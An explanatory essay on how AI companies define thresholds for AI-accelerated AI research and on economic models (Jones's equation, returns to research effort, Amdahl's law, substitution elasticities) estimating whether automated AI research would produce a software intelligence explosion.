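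The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it can bring about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that has reached a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

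A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, criticises the fivefold test for coming too late. At five times the normal speed, seven months bring almost three years of progress, all of it before the test is met. The post adds that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational improvement" or "several months", and that self-improvement was the only category in its GPT-5.5 safety report that no outside evaluator had tested. These are fair complaints about the fivefold test, though the alternative test for a superhuman research scientist could in principle give an earlier warning.

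The post itself proposes halting when an independent body judges that an AI's time horizon has passed two months. This is an ability threshold, and it would also be hard to measure. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said this was near the top of what it could measure without new tasks. Two months of working time is about twenty times as long as 16 hours.

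OpenAI may change its current wording. In May 2026, it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting the framework by August, after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has one threshold for speed and one for ability. A model reaches the speed threshold if its use has accelerated AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the ability threshold if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The framework calls for stronger protection against theft of the model at both thresholds. Google DeepMind also reviews the case that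 such a model is safe before releasing it, and the September 2025 version extended these reviews to large deployments inside the company.

The multiples in these policies are hard to compare because each company multiplies something different. An earlier proposal, Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, set the danger threshold at software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If a company's algorithms normally halve the computing it needs each year, tripling the pace means three halvings a year, or an eightfold gain. Anthropic's doubling applies to capabilities as a whole, which also depend on the amount of computing used in training. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software progress would have to run perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Forethought's tripling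 is therefore close to Anthropic's doubling, apart from their different baselines.

Here are the main definitions, sorted by kind:

| Kind | Threshold | Passed when |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Automated Coder (AI Futures) | AI can do all of a project's coding |
| Ability | Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures) | AI can do all AI software research and has the taste of the best human |
| Ability | Automatability (Cunningham and colleagues) | AI can match researchers' improvements at equal cost |
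| Ability | Recursive self-improvement (Anthropic) | AI can design and develop its successor on its own |
| Ability | Anthropic's policy, first route | One model could replace all research staff at competitive cost |
| Share of work | 99% automation (METR) | People are needed for only 1% of research tasks |
| Speed | Anthropic's policy, second route | Capabilities progress doubles, or the company expects it to, largely because of AI |
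| Speed | OpenAI's Critical level, one of two tests | A generation of improvement takes a fifth of its 2024 time, for several months |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Cunningham and colleagues | Percentage growth rises with the level of efficiency, with outside inputs fixed |

### Anthropic's announcement of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore the company's forecast, not a measurement showing that progress has doubled.

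Zinner compared the successive versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after the fact. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it had met the threshold. The safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concludes with some uncertainty that the model does not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the safety report covers a single model, while the filing describes where the company's research is heading.

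It makes sense to let expectations count because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for proof will take its precautions late. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. It also redacted some of its forecasts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that they could help competitors.

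Others think Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the announcement, found it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by 15 July, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra concluded from METR's evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

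A test of full automation alone would have missed this question. METR had made a similar criticism in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked how AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, which could also be dangerous. It also found the supporting staff survey too small and too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had since appeared that the model couldn't automate research in key fields.

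### Passing one threshold without another

AI could write nearly all of a company's code and still barely speed up its research. Suppose coding used to take 30% of researchers' time, and AI now does all of it instantly. Researchers get through their work about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70% takes as long as before. Research progress speeds up by less, because experiments also need chips. In METR's model, research output rises with labour raised to a power of at most 0.35, so a 1.4-fold gain in labour yields at most about 13% more research.

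Something like this is visible at Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. Output per engineer was then eight times its 2024 level in lines of code, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Code review had become a new bottleneck. A discussion of a post by Kwa on these figures considers a limiting case in which half of an engineer's time goes to work other than coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. Even instant coding could then no more than double the amount of code produced. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that the amount of other work per piece of code isn't fixed, or that much of the extra code is worth less.

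Progress can also double while people are still needed. Cotra estimates how much help researchers must be getting for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, software progress would have to be two to three times as fast. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. It then has to keep growing to hold the new pace, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's rough figure for the speed-up in labour in late 2026 is ten times. By METR's formula, that corresponds to 90% automation, so Anthropic could meet its speed threshold while people still do a tenth of all research tasks and the company is still far from having a model that could replace its whole research staff.

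AI could do 99% of the research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. In METR's model it can't start one, because Kwa left out the mechanisms that could produce it. At 99% automation, the model multiplies human labour by a hundred, but if the stock of chips is fixed, research output rises only about 1.6 to 5 times across the model's range of assumptions. Software still improves extremely fast by today's standards, but its percentage growth rate eventually declines unless people keep adding chips or labour faster. Someone who thinks AI can develop superhuman research taste would reject the assumption that rules out self-sustaining acceleration, as AI Futures would in many of its simulations.

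An AI that can do the work also won't necessarily be used to do it. A company might have an AI that could replace every researcher but too few chips to run more than a handful of copies, or a law might require human approval for each experiment. The AI would then have passed every ability threshold in the table while people still did most of the work.

Conversely, acceleration can be self-sustaining but slow. For example, a company's supply of chips and staff might freeze, halving its pace of progress, after which AI's contribution raises that pace by 10% each year. This would immediately meet the condition set by Cunningham and colleagues. But the company would take almost fifteen years to reach double its pace before the freeze and cross Anthropic's speed threshold.

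## Once AI does all the research, does progress speed up or slow down?

Suppose AI can do every task in AI research, and the company running it gets no new chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up the search for the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

Progress accelerates if the first effect pushes p above 1 in the growth equation dA/dt = k·Aᵖ. To find p, most researchers start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies.

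### Jones's equation

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for one another. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

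The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). Each time A doubles, a fixed team's growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is 1, the growth rate halves with each doubling, so the team adds the same amount to A each year. If β is 0, ideas don't get harder to find, and a fixed team can keep up exponential growth forever.

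Jones took β to be above zero, so growth fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. In Jones's account, that number did keep rising because better technology let the population grow exponentially, which in turn kept technology advancing exponentially.

### Replacing the researchers with chips

An AI company doesn't need population growth to get more researchers. If A is the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into research work, and C is the computing power available to run it, then

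L = C · A

If A doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much computing, so the same chips can run twice as many. Substituting this into Jones's equation, as Ord does, gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation again, with exponent p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 when λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research effort*, written r. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

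Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities cross 1 when λ = β, but they can otherwise differ. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's r is 1.5.

Neither δ nor C appears in the condition. Doubling the number of chips speeds up progress at every level of efficiency, but it can't turn fading growth into accelerating growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, which compares how much each AI improvement helps later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. In that model, too, the threshold needn't fall at any particular level of ability. Burtsev adds that companies that learn from each other can cross the threshold together even if none of them would alone.

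If λ is 1, r is also the number of times efficiency, A, doubles when cumulative research doubles. This is because Jones's equation then implies that A^β rises in proportion to all the research ever done (ignoring the field's starting efficiency), so doubling that research multiplies A by 2^r. At r = 1.5, efficiency and the AI workforce both rise 2.8-fold. At r = 0.7, they rise only 1.6-fold, which is too little for the workforce to keep up with the growing difficulty.

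So ideas can get harder to find while r is well above 1. Thorstad's semiconductor figures are a good example. If λ is 1, an eighteenfold rise in research per doubling, over a three-million-fold growth in capacity, gives a β of about 0.19 and an r of about 5. An industry with that r whose products did all its research would have accelerated. (The effort figure comes from research spending, which also pays for equipment, so r would be lower for labour alone.)

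### What different values of r would mean

With λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. It therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last, and at r = 0.7 it takes about 35% longer. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take:

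| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| 3rd | 10.9 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| 5th | 19.7 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10th | 87 months | 6 months | 3 weeks |
| All ten together | 27 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. A modest difference in r changes the time this takes from about two years to a working lifetime.

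But r describes only what happens after AI has taken over the research, and the takeover itself could cause a large one-off jump in speed. Suppose full automation immediately cuts the doubling time from six months to one. At r = 0.7, each doubling then takes longer than the last, and after six doublings the pace is back to what it was before automation. Those six doublings take about 14 months, instead of the three years they would have taken at the old pace. This might count as a small intelligence explosion, even though growth slowed throughout after the initial jump.

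The jump could be larger than that. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models produced around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or about one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million automated researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

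The speedup from a workforce of that size would depend on λ. If λ is 1, a thousand times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. If λ is 0.4, they make progress only about 16 times as fast.

### How researchers estimate r

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both grow at steady percentages, because in Jones's equation the extra effort must then exactly offset the extra difficulty.

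Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, checked this shortcut on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose development is unusually well recorded. They converted its rating gains since 2013 into the hardware speed-up that would have had the same effect, which gave them 255 measurements of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project's shared testing platform completed each day.

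Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so the shortcut of dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 2.4. Fitting the full equation to the detailed record gives only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The shortcut works only if growth is steady, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network.

In the best-documented case, chess software, the estimated r is slightly below 1, which means progress would slow down, although the error is too large to rule out 1. The fitted exponents are λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so if chess software could do its own research on fixed chips, each doubling would take only about 6% longer than the last. Daily tests are an odd measure of research effort here, though, because they use computing power, which stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion.

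The researchers also checked whether the equation describes real research. For Stockfish, they found significant evidence that more testing led to faster progress. For the American economy between 1948 and 2014, their best estimate of r is about 0.25, but they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

There is much less data on AI research than on chess. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had a single number for progress, an average efficiency doubling time of nine months between 2012 and 2022. One number can't determine several unknowns, so they started with very broad assumptions that put r between 0.03 and 37 with 90% probability, then used the data to narrow that range. Measuring effort by the number of published authors, they got central estimates for r of 1.44 in computer vision and 1.58 in reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial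 and error.

They also got 3.54 for programs that solve logic problems. This figure relies on a two-year doubling time, which they inferred from a paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the same method, using published papers as the measure of effort. Its central estimates are 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, the technology behind today's leading AI systems. The language-model estimate is the most favourable evidence for acceleration among the AI fields, since its whole 90% range is above 1.

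But Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power. From 2022 to 2025, staff grew at a continuous rate of about 85% a year and computing power at 130%. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight because it accounts for roughly that share of research spending. Total research input then grew at about 115% a year, while the efficiency of language models grew at about 110%, which makes r about 0.96. Changing the measure of effort from papers to one company's inputs halved r and moved it below the threshold.

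*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate of r. It relies mainly on the fall in computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test, combined with three estimates of training efficiency. Efficiency grows at 92% a year and staff at leading companies at 86%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07.

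Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates of r. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 4, found by dividing doubling times in several fields by the growth of research inputs. This is essentially the shortcut that almost tripled the figure for chess. Davidson and Tom Houlden, also in 2025, estimated r at 1.2 based on computer vision.

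| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, counting papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, counting papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
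| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | – |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing needed to run models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The rows are not fully independent, because three of them concern computer vision and most of the AI estimates combine an average rate of progress with some stand-in for effort. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values both above and below 1, so the data don't settle whether fully automated AI research would accelerate.

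### Why the estimates disagree

Nobody has a good measure of research effort. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which owe a great deal to computer vision and are used in the transformer, the design behind most language models. Counting only OpenAI's inputs leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than company inputs, so including them would raise the estimate of r. But they note that ideas from outside the big companies may be less useful, because they might not work at the scale of the largest models.

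With r so close to 1, small changes in the measure of effort can change the answer. Tadepalli considers staff growth rates from 64% to 115% a year plausible. With efficiency growth held at 92%, the lower rate gives an r of 1.44 and the higher rate gives 0.80.

The historical r may also be too high for a software intelligence explosion because computing power grew enormously during the years these estimates cover. Chan and colleagues point out that some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. A company with a fixed stock of chips might not have found such improvements, or benefited much from them.

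More chips also let researchers run more experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if research output depends on computing as heavily as OpenAI's spending suggests, r for labour alone is only a third as large, which puts all their estimates below 1. Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of chips would limit experiments that much, and two versions of the model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gave opposite answers.

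There are also reasons to think r is higher than estimated. Most estimates cover only the main training run and ignore later improvements, such as further training on particular skills or better tools for the AI. They also mostly model progress as adding more researchers rather than making them smarter. Ord therefore calls the result of this model an efficiency explosion or "labour explosion", and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was a better use of their time.

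Tadepalli uses Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, to illustrate the problem. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. If that's false, an increase in ability is worth more than any increase in the number of researchers, and r could be higher than it looks.

Nobody knows how to convert intelligence into a number of researchers. Most estimates for AI use training efficiency, the computing needed to produce a model of a given ability. But the number of researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, the computing needed to use the model. L = C · A holds exactly for inference efficiency, but it holds for training efficiency only if a model trained with twice the effective computing is worth exactly two of the old ones. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable.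 Ho and Whitfill add that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so an r for intelligence could also turn out lower.

### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues conclude from Ho and Whitfill's paper counts that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Eth, Davidson and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They acknowledge that the data are limited and the models simplified, but their conclusion is still stronger than the evidence supports, because the estimate from OpenAI's inputs in Ho and Whitfill's post is just below 1.

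To show what an r between 1.2 and 1.9 would mean, they average the exponents from Ho and Whitfill's three AI fields (vision, language and reinforcement learning), which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so progress is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of the current pace, all 8.5 take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

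The calculation assumes that AI has fully automated AI research, that r stays constant, and that nothing else holds progress back. It is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and so leaves out any jump from suddenly having millions of AI researchers.

Its value for λ is harder to defend. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, the opposite of what happens when researchers duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic and attribute it to data too poor to separate λ from β. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the pace takes about 23 months to rise tenfold. With λ still at 1, that time is about 14 months at r = 1.9 and just over three years at r = 1.2. The acceleration would be dramatic in every case, but the estimate of "about 1.5 years" is too precise.

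The ratio r would also have to stay above 1 through large gains in software efficiency. In the original calculation, software becomes about 360 times as efficient before the pace of progress reaches ten times its starting level. With λ = 1, the figure is almost 4,000. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. In Burtsev's model, too, if an approach to AI has a limit, progress stops accelerating itself somewhere below it, though a new approach could raise the limit.

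### Where the equation might fail

Economists developed Jones's equation for economies in which productivity and the number of researchers grow by a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, the AI workforce could grow a hundredfold within months or years, even if efficiency improves no faster than it does now. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

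The equation also sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough of them it allows any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Radford would have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to come before others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the software's current level limits how much adding researchers helps, but this version is harder to estimate from data. These objections apply mainly to the initial jump and to the most extreme speeds, and they don't show that r is below 1.

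A shortage of data could slow progress even if r is high. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028, and that people may struggle to provide useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly solved this problem by letting models learn from which of their own attempts succeed. This method may also suit AI research, because an AI can change a program, run it and see whether it improved. Biology often requires slow and expensive laboratory work. So AI might keep getting better at AI research while progressing much more slowly in other fields.

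### How to get a better estimate

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data, and experiments would now be more useful. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how many useful innovations they find. Others would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and how much of the progress in software really comes from better data. Very few organisations could test ideas at the largest scale, because doing so requires enough chips for a leading company's training run. A commenter on the post doubts that the plan is feasible and would instead study what stops AI from doing the real tasks in AI research.

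AI companies could improve the estimates now by publishing more about their spending. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

According to Tadepalli, the most valuable thing to measure is how fast efficiency is improving, because existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and r was above 1 in 56% of them. An explosion in this model requires both r above 1 and AI taking over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

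## Can progress speed up while people still do part of the research?

The ratio r describes research that AI does entirely on its own. Before AI reaches that point, people still do some of the tasks, and even a very fast AI has to wait for them to finish.

Suppose a project needs 100 hours of skilled work. AI takes over 60 of those hours and works ten times as fast as people, so it finishes its part in 6 hours. People still need 40 hours for the rest. The project now takes 46 hours, which is only about 2.2 times as fast as before.

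The general formula is

speedup = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

where a is the share of working time handed to AI and s is how much faster AI does that part. If AI does its part instantly, a/s is zero and the formula reduces to the 1 / (1 − f) in Kwa's automation model, so handing over 90% of the work gives a speedup of ten. No improvement in AI's speed can take it higher. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors when some of its steps have to run one after another.

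| Share of work handed to AI | AI twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI does 60% of the work, making it 100 times as fast as people instead of 10 hardly speeds up research overall. Raising AI's share to 90% more than doubles the overall speedup, even if AI gets no faster. At 99%, AI's speed matters again because so little human work is left to delay the research.

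The share a is a share of working time before the handover. People's 40 hours make up 87% of the 46-hour project, so someone who timed the work after the handover might conclude that AI does only 13% of it.

### When cheap work can replace expensive work

The formula assumes fixed proportions, meaning that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before. But researchers would change the mix. If writing code and running small tests took almost no time or money, a team could try twenty versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which one to try.

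Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one kind of work becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use σ% more of it relative to the other. Fixed proportions correspond to σ = 0. Allowing for substitution, the formula becomes

speedup = [(1 − a) + a/s^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ))

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) derives a formula of this kind, in which a is a share of the research budget and s is the gain in output per dollar. If σ is 0.5, doing 60% of the work 10 times as fast gives a speedup of 2.9 instead of 2.2, and doing 90% instantly gives a speedup of 100 instead of 10.

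Jones applies the model to research in general, where a third of spending initially goes to machines and other non-labour inputs. If people kept all their current tasks and σ were 0.5, making those inputs infinitely productive would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. The limit would rise to four times if AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks, and to 225 times if it took over 90% of them.

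These limits are generous because they assume that telescopes and centrifuges improve along with AI. If AI improves only half of the non-labour inputs, the 2.25 falls to 1.44. Jones therefore expects much larger gains in software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development, which depends heavily on experiments.

As long as σ is below 1, the remaining human tasks are essential and the speedup is still capped. If σ is 1 or more, enough AI work can make up for any shortage of human work, so there is no cap. Nobody has measured σ for the tasks that make up AI research. Economic models of AI mostly use values between 0.5 and 0.67, borrowed from estimates for whole economies. Across that range, if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the maximum speedup would be between 100 and about 1,000 times, compared with ten times under fixed proportions. A forecast of what 90% automation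 would do therefore depends heavily on σ.

### The case that human tasks cap growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones build this kind of cap into a model of long-run growth. Production in their model is only as strong as its weakest links, the tasks that people still do.

The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get cheaper, and people spend a growing share of their money on things that are harder to improve, so growth depends increasingly on the industries that improve slowly. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

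The same thing could happen in research. Suppose AI takes over 90% of research tasks and then automation stops. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, research output can rise tenfold, but after that only more people can raise it. In the 1995 equation for technological progress, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the tenfold rise in research makes percentage growth ten times as fast at first. But ideas get harder to find as technology improves, and growth has fallen back to its old rate by the time technology is 100 times as good, so automation brings a large one-off gain but no lasting change in the growth rate.

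Charles Jones still holds a version of this view in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He argues that economic growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit overall output, so the large gains will be delayed. In his example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Hard tasks could delay an explosion without weakening it. One participant in the forum discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* notes that the milestones AI Futures uses already allow for bottlenecks. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat people at every research task, including whichever one would otherwise hold up the rest. On this definition, a task that is hard to automate delays the milestone but doesn't reduce what AI can do after reaching it.

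### The reply that the cap can keep rising

The cap stays the same only if automation stops. Aghion and colleagues also consider the case where AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Suppose people do 10% of the research this year, 5% next year and 2.5% the year after. With fixed proportions, the maximum speedup rises from 10 to 20 to 40. The same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect on the cap as doubling the research staff every year.

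In their model, this is enough to sustain steady exponential growth without hiring anyone. Growth doesn't accelerate, because automation proceeds at a fixed pace regardless of how good AI has become. If better AI also sped up automation, the cap could rise faster and faster.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The simulation includes a second feedback loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research, so it doesn't test what software could do alone. Chan and colleagues count the result as indirect evidence that hard tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion. They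 add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow progress.

Growth can even become infinite while people keep doing a fixed share of the tasks, if σ is exactly 1. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which machines do only half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research. The example also relies on the economy building more and more machines, so it doesn't apply to a company with a fixed stock of chips.

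The benefit of automating a task also grows after a machine takes it over, because the machine improves faster than a person would. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that in the American economy, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The figures are preliminary, but at that rate, a machine that only matches a person when it takes over a task is twice as productive as a person about 23 years later. The growth of research therefore depends both on how many tasks AI can do and on how fast it improves at them.

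### Why an explosion needs two kinds of progress

Tadepalli builds a model of AI research around these two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, with longer tasks counting for more. *Efficiency* is how much AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. If an AI that can already write code starts writing better code with the same computing power, Tadepalli counts this as a gain in efficiency, though most people would call it a gain in capability.

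The model describes a *software intelligence explosion*, which comes only from better algorithms, data and code. The number of human researchers and the number of chips that run AI researchers are therefore fixed.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI equivalent to 9,000 more. AI can do 90% of the research tasks, and research requires the tasks in fixed proportions. If AI does that 90% and people do the other 10%, the company gets as much research done as 10,000 people could.

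Now suppose the only change is that the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips run the equivalent of 18,000 researchers. People can't do their tenth of the work any faster, so research output stays at 10,000. With some substitution, output would rise, but if σ is 0.5 it could never pass 100,000, however efficient the AI became. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, growth eventually slows. Aghion and colleagues describe this weak-link problem.

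If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, progress is limited instead by the size of the workforce. AI learns to do 95% of the tasks, but the chips still run only 9,000 AI researchers, who now have more kinds of work to cover. The company has the equivalent of 10,000 researchers in total, so it can't get more work done than 10,000 researchers could do, even if AI could do 99.9% of the tasks. Businesses in an ordinary economy could build more machines, but with fixed chips, the company can enlarge its AI workforce only by making the AI more efficient. If the workforce never grows, it can't sustain the pace of progress as ideas get harder to find.

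If the company makes both improvements, its output rises to 19,000.

To keep accelerating, the company needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli expresses this as two ratios, and growth eventually accelerates only if both are above 1:

- *Efficiency returns* are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. This is essentially r, applied to the cost of running AI.
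- *Capability returns* are the number of times the human cap doubles when cumulative research doubles. The cap is the most research the company could do if it had unlimited AI labour for the tasks that AI can do.

In this model, the human share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it, and growth can still accelerate without limit. So a software intelligence explosion doesn't require full automation, provided the human share shrinks quickly enough.

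Research can also speed up for a while even if both conditions aren't met. A company that suddenly automates half its work gets a boost even if its capability returns are below 1, but the boost fades. The two ratios describe what happens in the long run and don't show when acceleration would start.

### Turning time horizons into a share of the work

Capability is even harder to measure than efficiency, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks and a record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic has rated 378 categories of its own research work but published only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes 50% of the time, to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking.

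The method starts by assuming that only length makes a task hard, so an AI with a time horizon of eight hours can do every task that takes a skilled person less than eight hours and none that takes longer. The human share is the fraction of all research time that goes to tasks longer than the horizon.

To calculate that fraction, Tadepalli needs to know how research time divides between short and long tasks. The paper assumes that, beyond a certain length, the time spent on longer tasks falls by the same proportion whenever the length doubles (a Pareto tail). The best estimate is that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people must do 50% of the work today, the next three doublings reduce that share to 20%, 8% and then about 3%.

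Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Part of this growth came from bigger training runs, which a company with a fixed number of chips couldn't keep enlarging. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and counts only that part. On that estimate, software progress alone would cut the human share by just over two-thirds a year.

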